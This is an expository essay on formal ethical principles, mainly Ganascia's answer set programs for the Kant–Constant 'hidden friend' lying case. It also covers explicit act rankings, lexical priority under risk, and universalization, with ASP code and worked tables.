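# Generality and acceptability in formal ethical principles

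## The hidden friend and the terms of the trade-off

A formal ethical principle tests acts, or the rules behind them, by their form, without specifying particular acts as good or bad. The best-known example is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tests whether everyone could adopt the rule a person acts on without a contradiction. Such a principle can determine whether an act is required, permitted or forbidden without anyone deciding beforehand which acts are worse than others. It appeals to people partly because it does not depend on any particular creed or culture. But because it is not fitted to particular cases, it can also yield verdicts that many people reject, and one case has been the standard example of this for more than two centuries.

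The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (2007) updates a case that Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant disputed in 1797. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, he asks you to imagine that you live in occupied France during the Second World War and have hidden a friend in your home. The French militia or the Gestapo want him, and they ask you where he is. Would you follow the general rule to tell the truth, and so denounce him? In this report, "the hidden-friend case" refers to this scenario, and "denunciation" means telling the pursuers the truth.

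Ganascia stipulates that you know a true answer will lead to your friend's murder, and that you must answer, either truthfully or with a lie. A real person might refuse to speak or send the pursuers away with a vague remark, but those options would let everybody avoid the question the case is meant to raise, which is whether the duty to tell the truth still holds when the truth would get someone killed.

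Ganascia wrote three moral theories as computer programs and ran the case through each: an Aristotelian theory that ranks acts, Kant's theory, and Constant's theory, which allows exceptions. The Kantian program returned the verdict that you must tell the truth, even though your friend dies. Ganascia saw an advantage in Kant's theory because the verdict comes from a formal principle, so nobody has to state any preference among acts. He saw a "great disadvantage" in that "many people will not agree with its conclusions", since they will not accept that you have to denounce a friend you are sheltering.

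Ganascia used the case to introduce a dispute, not to refute Kant. Moral generalists think morality rests on general principles, while moral particularists think it has to refer to each particular situation. He didn't take a side, and said he wanted to understand the logic on which the classical ethical systems rely. He also wanted rules of conduct that would give some discretion to software like the experimental assistants he had heard about at a 2006 symposium. These arranged people's travel and appointments, and one rang its owner at 3 a.m. to report that his 10 o'clock flight would be late. In *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents*, an abstract written a few months after the symposium, he had already used the hidden-friend case to argue for a system of conflicting rules in which the most specific rule wins.

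### Two senses of generality

Ganascia praises the Kantian principle for its generality, by which he means that there is no need to state preferences among acts. This is generality as economy of premises, and a principle has more of it the fewer premises it needs about particular acts. People also call a principle general when it settles many different cases, which is generality as scope. A principle can be general in one sense but not the other, as Ganascia's own programs show.

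His Kantian program has few premises and a narrow scope. It contains no list of better and worse acts. Its only premise about a particular kind of act is that nobody can trust a person who has adopted lying as a rule, which describes what lying does to trust but not how bad lying is. The program also requires an ideal society to contain somebody whom one can trust. This is enough to deal with lying, but not with theft or assault, because nothing in the program connects either of them with trust. To get a verdict on theft, someone would have to work out what theft makes impossible when everyone practises it, and add that to the program.

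The Aristotelian program's rules compare the worst consequences of the available acts and select the least unjust act. They apply to any acts, whether lies, murders or meals, but only once somebody has supplied an explicit ranking, a list of premises about which acts or outcomes are worse than others. Ganascia acknowledges that this list depends on the culture, surroundings or personal commitments of whoever writes it. If the list doesn't compare lying with murder, the program cannot choose between lying to the Gestapo and giving up the friend.

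The word has kept both meanings in the later literature, even within one research group. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026), which Ganascia co-wrote, describes its framework as "general by design". This is a claim about scope, meaning that a new moral situation calls for new parameters but no new rules. The paper's main case is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner has to decide what to tell the soldiers hunting his comrade, and it shows that two variants of the story need only small changes to the inputs. Its version of Kant's theory is not especially economical, since it starts from two duties as premises, to be honest and to avoid maleficence, which includes enabling a murder. With both duties in force, and no better option such as silence open to the prisoner, every answer he could give is forbidden. This differs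 from the verdict in Ganascia's Kantian program, which has no separate duty to avoid enabling a murder.

Economy and scope make acceptability harder to achieve in different ways. Someone who writes an explicit ranking can adjust it line by line until the verdicts match what people think, but this requires more premises. A formal principle has no such lines to adjust, so an unwelcome verdict stays unless some other part of the argument changes. A principle with wider scope reaches more cases, so it has more chances to produce a verdict that people will not accept. Ganascia's trade-off is mainly between economy and acceptability.

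### What people reject

Acceptability is the degree to which a principle's verdicts match what most people judge on reflection. It is a fact about people, so showing that a principle is true or false takes a further argument. Ganascia's remark that many people will disagree with the Kantian verdict is plausible, but it is his own estimate. He cites no survey, and "many" is a weaker claim than "most". Early in the same paper, he also describes an ethical system as a decision procedure based on statements on which almost all of us agree. On that description, a principle whose consequences many people refuse would already be in some difficulty, though he does not pursue this.

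It also matters what people find unacceptable. They may object to the verdict, the principle behind it, or a person who acts on it, and one of these objections can be sound even if the others are not.

The verdict in the hidden-friend case is that you must tell the pursuers where your friend is. Someone can reject that verdict without having heard of Kant.

Rejecting a principle's verdict does not require rejecting the principle. The verdict follows from the principle together with the facts of the case and, usually, further premises, such as one about what would happen to trust if everybody lied. Anyone who rejects the verdict has to give up at least one of these, but the problem may be that the facts are incomplete or that the premise about trust is false. A person can also accept the verdict and still reject the principle, for example by believing that God forbids all lying and that Kant's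 test is irrelevant.

Judgements of the person are even less fixed. If a man hands his guest over to killers because he believes that he may never lie, some people would call him a traitor, and others would think him sincere and terribly mistaken. Similarly, somebody who believes that every lie is wrong may admire the woman who lies to the Gestapo. Ganascia invites this sort of judgement when he mentions hospitality, because a host who gives up a guest seems to break a special bond. His Kantian program has no term for hospitality or friendship. It represents the case as a question that calls for an answer, and the murder that follows from a true answer plays no part in the test.

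Ganascia's own complaint is about the verdict. He says he went on to model Constant's theory because the Kantian conclusion is unpopular.

### How answer set programming works

All three programs use answer set programming (ASP), in which the programmer writes rules and software called a solver computes every consistent set of conclusions from them. The programmer doesn't specify how to do the calculation. In the draft textbook *Answer Set Programming*, Lifschitz (2019) compares ordinary programs to commands and ASP programs to statements, which can be true or false.

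The simplest statement is a fact, such as `bird(tweety).`, which means that Tweety is a bird. A rule has a conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right, separated by `:-`, which means "if". A capital letter such as X stands for any individual the program names. In English, Lifschitz's first rule is that a country is large if its population is greater than that of the United Kingdom. Given the 2015 populations of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom as facts, a solver concludes that France and Germany are large.

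ASP has two kinds of negation. Classical negation, written `-p`, means that p is false, while `not p` means only that nothing in the program proves p. *Answer Set Programming*, a primer by Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), illustrates the difference with an example from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. A pedestrian at a railway crossing could follow the rule "walk if you cannot show that a train is coming" or the rule "walk if you can show that no train is coming". Someone who has not looked along the track will walk under the first rule and wait under the second.

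The same choice arises with moral rules. Suppose a stranger you know nothing about knocks and asks where your friend is. If your rule is to tell the truth unless you can show that the caller is a murderer, you owe him the truth. If your rule is to tell the truth when you can show that the caller is not a murderer, it does not yet require anything of you.

A constraint is a rule with nothing on the left, and it forbids a combination of statements. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that no person is both dead and breathing. Ganascia uses a constraint to stop his agent from choosing two different acts in answer to the same question.

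An answer set is a set of statements that satisfies every rule and constraint, contains no contradiction, and includes only what the program supports. Lifschitz passes on a maxim for the last condition: "believe in nothing you are not forced to believe".

Combining an ordinary rule with `not` gives a default rule, which holds unless an exception can be shown to apply. In the program below, the first two lines supply some birds, and the last two are the standard example as Gupta and colleagues write it.

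```
bird(tweety).
bird(opus).
flies(X) :- bird(X), not exception(X).
exception(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The third line means that a bird flies unless it can be proved to be an exception, and the fourth means that penguins are exceptions. Nothing in the program proves that Tweety or Opus is a penguin, so neither is an exception, and the solver derives that both fly. The program's only answer set contains the two facts together with `flies(tweety)` and `flies(opus)`.

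Now add a fifth line, `penguin(opus).` The fourth line makes Opus an exception, the condition in the third line fails for him, and `flies(opus)` drops out of the answer set. Tweety still flies. Nobody has changed or deleted a rule, and yet a conclusion has gone. This cannot happen in ordinary deductive logic, where whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more, and logicians call reasoning that lacks this property non-monotonic. Note too that the new answer set does not contain the statement that Opus cannot fly. It merely lacks the statement that he can. To get the stronger conclusion one would have to add a rule with classical negation, `-flies(X) :- penguin(X).`

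Many philosophers and computer scientists think that moral rules such as "tell the truth" have exceptions, just as "birds fly" does. This is why Ganascia chose ASP, although he also used it for theories without exceptions.

A program can also have several answer sets. Eiter and colleagues describe a man named Dilbert who counts as single if nothing proves him a husband, and as a husband if nothing proves him single. The program has one answer set for each possibility and gives no reason to prefer either. The premises of a moral program require you to tell the truth if you do so in every answer set, but leave the choice open if you lie in one and tell the truth in another. Or a program may have no answer set, for instance because it contains both a statement and its classical negation. The same would happen if a program expressed each duty as a constraint and no available act could satisfy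 them all.

The solver guarantees only that the verdict follows from the written lines. It doesn't check whether those lines represent Kant fairly, so readers of Kant have to judge that. Even so, Ganascia (2007), in *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, the journal version of the work, expects the method to clarify the assumptions of ethical theories and make the theories easier to compare rigorously. Anyone who encodes a theory has to write down every premise, because the solver has nothing else to work with. If people reject a verdict, a reader can change one line at a time to see which premise produced it.

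## Ranking acts explicitly

Ganascia's Aristotelian program, which looks for the least unjust act, can derive that you should lie to protect your friend, but only after someone adds the premise that a lie is better than a murder.

### The Aristotelian program, rule by rule

`consequence(A,C)` means that C is a consequence of the act A. Ganascia counts every act as a consequence of itself, so a lie is weighed even if it has no other consequences. For the hidden-friend case, he adds that telling the truth leads to a murder. He regards these lines as facts about physical causes and concludes that science contributes to ethics, because judging an act well requires knowing what it will cause.

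Ganascia uses `worse(A,B)` to mean that A is worse than B, and his program for Constant's theory uses it too. Science does not supply this explicit ranking, and Ganascia allows the values behind it to be utilitarian, Epicurean or religious.

The program next finds the worst consequence of each act. It discards a consequence if the same act has a worse one, and keeps the rest. If two consequences are each worse than the other, it keeps both.

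It then compares the acts. The two rules below shorten Ganascia's names. In them, A and B are acts, and C and D are their worst consequences.

```
just(A)   :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(D,C), not unjust(A).
unjust(A) :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(C,D), not just(A).
```

The first line means that A is just if the worst consequence of some act B is worse than A's, unless the program can prove that A is unjust. The second line means that A is unjust if its worst consequence is worse than that of some act B, unless the program can prove that A is just. If only one of these rules applies to an act, the `not` at the end makes no difference. If both apply, the solver can label the act either way, just as Dilbert could be single or a husband.

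Finally, the program selects any act that answers the pursuers' question and that it cannot prove unjust. One constraint rules out giving two different answers, and another rules out giving none.

### Two bad acts and a missing comparison

Suppose you think that lying and murder are both bad, but you have never compared them. Ganascia represents this with default rules. A lie is worse than any other act unless some line of the program makes the lie better, and the same goes for murder. It follows that a lie and a murder are each worse than the truth, and also that each is worse than the other. These last two conclusions don't contradict each other in the program because no rule prevents two acts from each being worse than the other.

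Telling the truth has two consequences, the act itself and the murder, and the murder is worse. Lying has only one consequence, the lie itself. So the program has to compare the murder with the lie. Because each is worse than the other, both rules apply to both answers, which leaves four ways to label the two answers.

| Telling the truth | Lying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| just | unjust | you denounce your friend |
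| unjust | just | you lie |
| just | just | excluded, because you would give two answers |
| unjust | unjust | excluded, because you would give no answer |

Two of the four survive, and nothing in the program favours either. This is why Ganascia finds that half of the answer sets contain the denunciation and half contain the lie.

He then adds the premise `better(tell(P,lie), murder)`, which means that a lie is better than a murder. The program can no longer derive that a lie is worse than a murder, only that a murder is worse than a lie. Nothing now supports calling the truthful answer just, so it is classed as unjust, and you lie in every answer set.

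Ganascia says that the only way to exclude the denunciation within this system is to write in such a preference "without any justification". The solver would also accept the opposite premise. If you wrote that a murder is better than a lie, every answer set would have you denounce your friend.

People can give reasons for thinking murder is worse than lying. Murder takes away everything the victim has, while a lie to a murderer only deprives him of information he wants for a terrible purpose. But the program contains only the comparison somebody drew from these reasons, not the reasons themselves.

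### Wright's objections

In the journal version of the work, Ganascia puts the exemption for murder in the `worse` rule, which makes a lie worse than any act that is neither a murder nor another lie. Wright quotes the rule in *Rightful Machines* (2018), a master's thesis on how machines should handle conflicts between duties, and reports that with this rule every answer set requires telling the truth.

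The rule she quotes appears to have the opposite effect. If the other rules match those of the conference version, including the one that makes murder bad, then a murder is worse than a lie but not vice versa, and you lie in every answer set, as you did after the added premise.

Wright's result would follow if the program had no rule making murder worse than something else. The only comparison left would be that a lie is worse than the truth, so the program would favor telling the truth. But she also reports Ganascia's remark that, once he removes the exemption, lying is unjust in some answer sets and murder is unjust in others. Murder could be unjust only if it were worse than something else. So the program almost certainly has such a rule, and the two versions agree.

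She also objects that the program does not represent Aristotle's ethics. It judges acts by their consequences, whereas for an Aristotelian good judgement matters above all, and the right act is the one that a person of good character would choose. She seems to be right, since nothing in the program refers to character. But a programmer who wanted to represent Aristotle better would still have to know how a person of good character compares a lie with a murder, and write the answer down as a premise.

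Wright doubts that such a program serves any purpose, because its answer sets only reflect choices Ganascia made while encoding it. Ganascia's own comment about the missing justification is similar. The program does at least isolate the choice, since a reader can see that the whole verdict depends on one line.

### What a ranking costs

One extra line is enough to save your friend, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of acts, because the programmer has to compare each new act with all the earlier ones. With n acts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 1 pair for two acts, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Ganascia's default rules save some of this work, since a single line makes lying worse than every harmless act, such as eating or talking. But they leave any two bad acts tied, so a programmer who includes ten kinds of wrongdoing could still have 45 ties to break.

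The number of comparisons can be lower. If murder is worse than theft and theft is worse than lying, then murder is presumably worse than lying. Ganascia's program lacks a general rule of this kind, but a programmer who added one could order ten acts with nine comparisons between neighbours. But many people think that lying to a murderer is different from lying to a court, and each such distinction adds another act to the list. The program derives none of the comparisons from anything more basic, whether there are nine or 45.

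Some programs learn the comparisons instead. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes MedEthEx, which advises on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medication. Both learn when one act is preferable to another by using inductive logic programming, a method that searches for general rules to fit a set of examples. Nobody has to write out every pair, but people still have to judge the examples, and the learned rules are no better founded than those judgements.

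### Ranking properties instead of acts

Ranking a few properties that acts can have, and deriving the ranking of the acts from them, takes less work than ranking the acts explicitly. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes this as a way to build values into an AI system throughout its development. The basic idea is older, and the paper credits Dennis and colleagues with ranking an autonomous system's plans by ethical principles in 2016.

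Their ethical model is a list of properties, each with a priority number and a mark that shows whether it is a strict rule. For each property i, the violation predicate vᵢ(a) equals 1 if the act a violates the property and 0 if it does not. The sum of the predicates at one priority level is the number of violations at that level, written V₁₀₀(a) for level 100.

To compare two acts, the program starts at the highest level and works down until it finds a level where the totals differ. The act with fewer violations at that level is better, regardless of the totals at lower levels. The priority numbers only rank the properties, so a property with a priority of 100 is not necessarily twice as valuable as one with a priority of 50.

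In their illustrative list, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, non-manipulation 60, truthfulness 50, privacy 40 and keeping commitments 30. Non-discrimination is a strict rule. The program rejects any act that breaks a strict rule if another act breaks none, regardless of how the acts compare at the numbered levels.

In Drechsler and Plump's first example, an attacker asks for a person's location, which makes it very close to the hidden-friend case. The following totals include only life and truthfulness.

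| Priority level | Telling the truth | Lying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (protection of life) | V₁₀₀ = 1 | V₁₀₀ = 0 |
| 50 (truthfulness) | V₅₀ = 0 | V₅₀ = 1 |

The highest level at which the answers differ is 100. The lie has fewer violations there, so you should lie. A true answer may also breach your friend's privacy and break a promise to shelter him, and a lie manipulates the pursuers, but these violations don't change the result because the comparison ends at level 100.

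The program has no rule that specifically permits lying to save a life. Drechsler and Plump deliberately write no exceptions for particular acts, because they want exceptions to result from comparing independent properties. The program also records that the lie violated truthfulness, even though it was the best act available. Many people would likewise lie to the Gestapo without hesitation and still call it a lie.

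The method needs far fewer premises than a ranking of acts. Eight properties that an act can violate or respect give 256 possible combinations, and comparing every pair of combinations would take 32,640 judgements. An ordered list of the eight properties replaces all these judgements and covers any act, provided somebody can say which properties the act violates.

But it is still an explicit ranking, because someone has to put life above truthfulness. If the two had the same priority, each answer would have one violation at that level, and the program would report that the model gives no decision, which corresponds to Ganascia's even split. Drechsler and Plump prefer reporting this openly to choosing arbitrarily, because a person can then step in. If somebody marked truthfulness as a strict rule, the lie would be inadmissible, since telling the truth breaks no strict rule, and you would have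 to denounce your friend. Making the rule strict means changing one `false` to `true` in the C code. Drechsler and Plump do not claim that their ordering is correct for everybody, and they expect institutions with different values to change it.

### Absurd sacrifices

The programmer can choose the order of the ranking but cannot always avoid verdicts that people reject, because some of them result from the fixed way the program applies any order. One violation at the top outweighs any number of violations further down. Philosophers call this lexical or lexicographic priority, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second.

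Strict rules obviously cause trouble. Drechsler and Plump illustrate them with a discriminatory act that would avoid a minor inconvenience. The program rejects the act, and few people will object. But it would also reject the act if it were the only way to save somebody's life, because strict rules come before protection of life.

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, rank whole moral theories, and one of their rankings has a similar result. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some that he has no permission to take. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he takes hers, his chance is 75%, but Carla has a 25% chance of dying. Counting expected deaths favours taking the insulin (0.5, against 0.84 for waiting), but if an absolute rule against stealing is ranked first, Hal has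 to wait.

A different fault comes from the violation predicates, which record whether an act endangers life but not how many lives. Suppose you are hiding ten people, and their pursuers will kill them all if you tell the truth. If you lie, they will shoot one neighbour in reprisal. Both answers violate protection of life and the rule against serious harm. If they do not differ over autonomy, the comparison moves down to non-manipulation and truthfulness, where the lie does worse. The program therefore selects the truth, and ten people die instead of one. A programmer could fix this by counting the lives at stake.

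The problem with small risks is much harder to fix. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines that a friend is getting a headache and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. The drive has a 0.00000001 chance of killing somebody. To give life strict priority over headaches, he represents each outcome by a pair of numbers, the first for deaths and the second for headaches. The drive has an expected value of (−0.00000001, 0), and staying at home has a value of (0, −1). Staying at home has the better first number, so you must stay at home. You would have to do so even if a million friends had headaches, because that would change only the second number.

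Drechsler and Plump's program would give the same verdict if its user counted every risk of death as a violation. Their description of the property uses the phrase "substantial danger", which presumably excludes an ordinary drive, but then somebody has to decide how much danger is substantial.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that every answer to this question is bad. If any risk triggers the higher duty, morality becomes absurdly demanding, because almost every act has some chance of violating it. If only certainty triggers it, the duty almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. He illustrates this with a view he takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that required certainty of guilt could never convict anybody. A court system that accepts less is virtually certain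 to punish some innocent people, and those who set it up know this.

The remaining option is to apply the higher duty only when the risk exceeds a threshold. Huemer objects that two acts can then each be permissible, whether or not you do the other, although doing both is forbidden. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of killing somebody, and you are considering two very beneficial acts that each carry an independent 0.9% chance. Each act is below the threshold, but doing both carries a chance of about 1.8%. You could reply that anyone who has already taken the first risk may not take the second. But then what you may do today depends on the risks you took earlier, and the theory needs a rule for how far back to count.

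Other philosophers have tried to make thresholds work. In *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), Chad Lee-Stronach argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and he ignores outcomes whose probability is low enough. Smith builds on this idea but finds a further difficulty, which is that the verdict can depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose an enormous pile of painkillers contains ten poisonous pills, and the chance of picking any particular one of them is just low enough to ignore. If you treat the ten possible poisonings as separate outcomes, you can ignore each of them and hand your friend a pill, but if you treat them as a single outcome, the risk is too high and you may not. Smith therefore defines negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is.

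A fixed probability threshold treats a small risk of killing one person like the same risk of killing a billion. *Absolutist AI* (2023) therefore proposes combining the probability with the severity of the violation and rounding the result, so that a tiny risk to one person rounds to zero but the same risk to a billion people may not. Huemer's problem still seems to return, because two risks that each round to zero may add up to one that doesn't.

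Assigning weights instead of strict priorities leads to the opposite complaint. Kolker and colleagues point out that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, then ten injuries are as bad as a death, which does not match most people's intuitions. With any finite weights, enough headaches will outweigh a life, and Smith notes that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it obvious that they never could.

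Strict priority still has defenders. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends a ladder of moral requirements in which a robot satisfies the higher ones before it considers the lower ones. In one example, a robot may disobey an instruction to take the car and fetch a coffee, because obeying would violate the higher requirement not to kill. According to the paper, such a ladder is substantially harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain, but the difficulty is manageable if the robot can fall back to a safe state.

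Drechsler and Plump call their scheme intentionally simple and admit that a complete order of priorities is "potentially too rigid". They suggest thresholds, partial orders, priorities that vary with context, and some treatment of uncertainty, but develop none of these. A threshold would have to meet Huemer's objection. A partial order, which leaves some properties unranked, would avoid some bad verdicts by giving no verdict, and a person would have to decide those cases. Priorities that vary with context could put truthfulness first in a courtroom and life first when killers are at the door. But somebody would have to write a separate ordering for each kind of situation, and the number of premises would start to grow again.

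## Deriving the verdict from universalization

Ganascia's Aristotelian program needed a ranking of acts that it could not justify. He turned to Kant because Kant's theory is supposed to derive the justification from the form of a rule alone.

### The Formula of Universal Law

Ganascia encodes the Formula of Universal Law, a version of the categorical imperative under which you may act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the rule a person acts on, and it usually pairs an act with a purpose, such as "I will make a false promise in order to get money". To test a maxim, you suppose that everyone acts on it and ask whether a contradiction follows. Philosophers call this test universalization.

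*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) retells Kant's example of false promising with a woman named Karli, who needs money to travel and is thinking of getting it from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay it. Karli has to imagine a world in which everyone who needs money makes false promises. Jan would not believe her in that world, so Karli would get nothing. She therefore cannot coherently intend to get the money this way and also will that everybody in her position do the same. As Wright puts it, she would be making an unreasonable exception for herself. It does not matter whether Karli would like living in such a world. Olson warns against confusing Kant's test with the Golden Rule, which does depend on what you would want other people to do.

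Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction, and Olson describes three readings. On the logical reading, you cannot conceive of the act in the imagined world, because promising would not exist if everybody promised falsely. On the teleological reading, the universal practice conflicts with purposes that rational beings have by nature, such as happiness. On the practical reading, the act would no longer achieve its purpose. Olson adopts the practical reading, partly because it can deal with violence. Murder does not depend on any convention, so a world full of murderers is easy to conceive. But if everybody were ready to kill for money, you would be unlikely to keep the money you killed for.

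### The Kantian program

Ganascia first deletes everything in the Aristotelian program that expresses a value, including `worse`, `better` and `just`. In the resulting program, an agent performs an act if its maxim is to do so, and it may adopt any maxim that passes the universalization test.

You can answer the question truthfully or with a lie, and a constraint stops you from adopting both maxims. The lines below give the working version of the test, with Ganascia's names shortened. In them, `i` stands for the person applying the test, whom he calls "I".

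```
maxim(P,S)   :- person(P), maxim(i,S).
untrusted(P) :- maxim(P,lie).
trusted(P)   :- person(P), not untrusted(P).
society      :- trusted(P).
:- not society.
```

The first line copies your maxim to every person. The second means that nobody can trust a person whose maxim is to lie. The third is a default rule that lets one trust anyone the program cannot prove untrustworthy. The fourth means that a society is possible if it contains at least one person one can trust, and the last line removes every answer set in which no such society is possible.

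Now suppose that there are three people, you, Peter and Paul.

| Your maxim | Peter's maxim | Paul's maxim | Trustworthy people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie | lie | lie | none | the solver removes the answer set |
| truth | truth | truth | all three | the answer set survives |

You must adopt one of the two maxims, because Ganascia keeps the earlier requirement that you answer. In the only remaining answer set, you tell the pursuers where your friend is, so the premises require the denunciation.

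No line in this program forbids lying or compares a lie with anything else. Ganascia stresses that the result concerns the right to lie and "does not mean that I never lie". He is thinking of someone who lies without accepting that people may lie, but his program cannot represent that person. In the program, you perform an act only if you have adopted the maxim behind it, so even a lie told in a moment of weakness would mean that you had adopted lying as a rule to live by.

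### Why Peter may lie

Ganascia then adds a rule under which Peter lies if he knows that the truth could lead to a murder. Suppose Peter is also hiding somebody, and you have adopted the maxim of telling the truth. The copying line gives Peter that maxim, but the new rule also gives him the maxim of lying, which is enough to make him untrustworthy. You can still trust Paul, so the answer set remains. Ganascia says the only consequence is that he will not trust Peter.

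This seems odd at first, because Peter is lying for exactly the reason you would have. The program allows his lie because it copies only your maxim. Even if you gave Paul the same rule, leaving you as the only trustworthy person, the society line would still hold, because you are one of the people it counts. So the program allows everybody except you to lie to save a friend.

A reasonable explanation is that Kant's formula is a test each person applies to his own maxim, and the program represents one person applying it. If Peter ran the program with himself as `i`, it would require him to tell the truth. But then Ganascia's remark that the program can accept Peter's lie means only that another person's test of his own maxim does not test Peter's.

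### A rule printed backwards

The program as printed in Ganascia's conference paper gives a different result and requires you to lie. The society line appears twice, both times with a `not` in front of the trust condition, so a world is ideal if it contains somebody whom one *cannot* trust. If you lie, nobody is trustworthy, so the condition holds and the answer set survives. If you tell the truth, everybody is trustworthy, so the condition fails and the solver removes the answer set.

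This is almost certainly a misprint. Ganascia reports the opposite result and says that he coded all his formalizations and tested them with a solver. *Simulation des raisonnements éthiques par logiques non-monotones* (Larroque 2014), a French survey of such programs, gives the line without the `not`, as do Larroque's slides for the same conference. Still, a single misplaced word reverses the verdict and leaves a program that looks just as Kantian, so it is worth tracing a program by hand before drawing conclusions from it.

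### The premises behind the denunciation

The denunciation depends on both the principle that you should act only on maxims everyone could adopt and four features of the program: how it copies a maxim, how it describes an act of speech, what it requires of a society, and which acts it makes available to you. The table shows the result of changing these features one at a time.

| Premise | Change | Maxims that survive |
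|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes over your maxim | delete the copying line | truth, lie |
| A lie is a lie, whoever hears it | add the listener, and let a lie cost you only that listener's trust | truth, lie |
| A society needs somebody trustworthy | delete the constraint | truth, lie |
| You must either lie or tell the truth | add refusing to answer | truth, refusal |

Each change removes the requirement to denounce your friend, but none requires you to protect him, since telling the truth is still permitted in every row. Many people who reject Ganascia's verdict think that giving up the friend is wrong, so a program that merely leaves the choice open would still be unacceptable to them.

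Without the copying line, you are the only liar, so Peter and Paul remain trustworthy and the society survives. This is unsurprising, since the copying line is what makes the program a test of universalization. The line can be written in several ways, however, and they give different verdicts.

In the journal version of the program, as Wright quotes it, copying is a default rule, so each person adopts your maxim unless he has a different one of his own. Peter therefore no longer has two incompatible maxims. But suppose Paul always tells the truth, whatever others do. If you adopt lying, Peter copies you and Paul does not. You can still trust Paul, so if the program also has the society constraint, your lie passes the test. One person who always tells the truth would thus make lying permissible for everyone else. The conference version avoids this because Paul gets your maxim in addition to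 his own and loses everyone's trust.

Olson's logic instead generalizes a maxim by replacing its names with variables, so that Karli's plan to deceive Jan becomes a law that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. Only people who share the purpose do the act. In the case of the hidden friend, the law is that everyone who wants to save a friend lies to somebody. Paul is hiding nobody, so he has no reason to lie under this law, and others can still trust him. Ganascia's program cannot distinguish Paul from someone who is hiding a friend, because the only purpose it includes is answering the question.

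In Ganascia's Kantian program, an act of telling has a speaker and is either true or a lie, but it has no listener. Lying to the Gestapo is therefore the same act as lying to your wife or to a court, and when the program gives your maxim to everyone, it produces a world in which people lie in answer to questions in general. Ganascia left out the listener deliberately, because he thinks Kant treats speech as a public act, whereas Constant treats it as communication between particular people.

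If the program recorded the listener, you could adopt the maxim of lying to killers. If everyone did so, killers could trust nobody, but Peter could still trust Paul, provided the trust rule changed as well. Larroque's version of the program lets each maxim specify a situation, but its trust rule ignores it, so a person who lies in one situation becomes untrustworthy in all of them. How much detail a maxim may contain is a large question, and Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for now because people could tailor the circumstances to get the verdict they want.

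**The trust condition.** Copying a maxim does not produce a contradiction by itself. A world in which everybody lies may be horrible, but it is logically consistent, so the solver would accept it without the society constraint. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) warned that a simple consistency test might be vacuous because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, and he suggested that "buttressing" rules might enhance the test. The trust condition is such a rule, and the contradiction here comes entirely from it.

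The trust condition in Ganascia's program requires only one trustworthy person. If it required everyone to be trustworthy, Peter's lie would leave the program with no answer set, and so it would give no verdict.

A different change reverses the verdict. When Ganascia describes a harmonious society later in the paper, he imagines people who can trust almost anyone "without fear of being betrayed". But betrayal is exactly what your friend has to fear from you if you tell the truth. A programmer could replace the rule about liars with this one:

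```
untrusted(P) :- maxim(P,truth), leads_to(truth,murder).
```

The program counts a person as untrustworthy if their maxim is to tell the truth when the truth will get somebody killed. If you adopt that maxim, everyone does, and a fugitive has nobody to turn to, so the solver removes the answer set in which you tell the truth. If you lie, everybody remains trustworthy in this sense. The program therefore concludes that you must lie. It reaches this verdict by universalizing your maxim and requiring trust, as Ganascia's program does.

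Both kinds of trust are valuable, so a programmer might well want to include both rules. But then lying leaves nobody whose word you can believe, and telling the truth leaves nobody you can trust with your life. No one is trustworthy in either case, so the program has no answer set.

The verdict changes if you may also refuse to answer and the program counts a refusal as a way of dealing with the question. If you adopt refusal, Peter and Paul refuse too. Nobody lies, so all three of you are trustworthy and the society survives. The maxim of telling the truth still passes. The program now has two answer sets, one in which you denounce your friend and another in which you keep quiet, so the denunciation is no longer required.

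Lying remains forbidden, which suggests that the program supported a prohibition on lying, not a duty to inform the pursuers. The prohibition became such a duty only because Ganascia had excluded every other response. Someone who rejects the verdict could therefore accept the whole test and object only to the stipulation that you must speak.

### Wright's objections to the Kantian program

Wright argues that this program, like the Aristotelian one, misrepresents the theory and produces answer sets that only reflect the programmer's choices.

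Wright objects to the theory because Ganascia puts the categorical imperative in consequentialist terms. The program rejects lying because a general practice of lying would have an intolerable consequence, the loss of trust. Critics of Kant, most famously John Stuart Mill, have read him this way, but Wright thinks Kant would have rejected this reading. Ganascia's own commentary supports her, since he calls a society with a right to lie a nightmare and the consequence of accepting such a right catastrophic.

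The program is not consequentialist in the ordinary sense, though. A consequentialist would count your friend's death, but the test leaves it out. You could replace one murder with a thousand and get the same verdict. The program also doesn't weigh the loss of trust against any benefit. Its verdict depends entirely on one consequence, which would occur only in an imaginary world. But Wright correctly notes that this is not yet a contradiction in anybody's will. A person could intend to lie, foresee that universal lying would destroy trust, and not mind.

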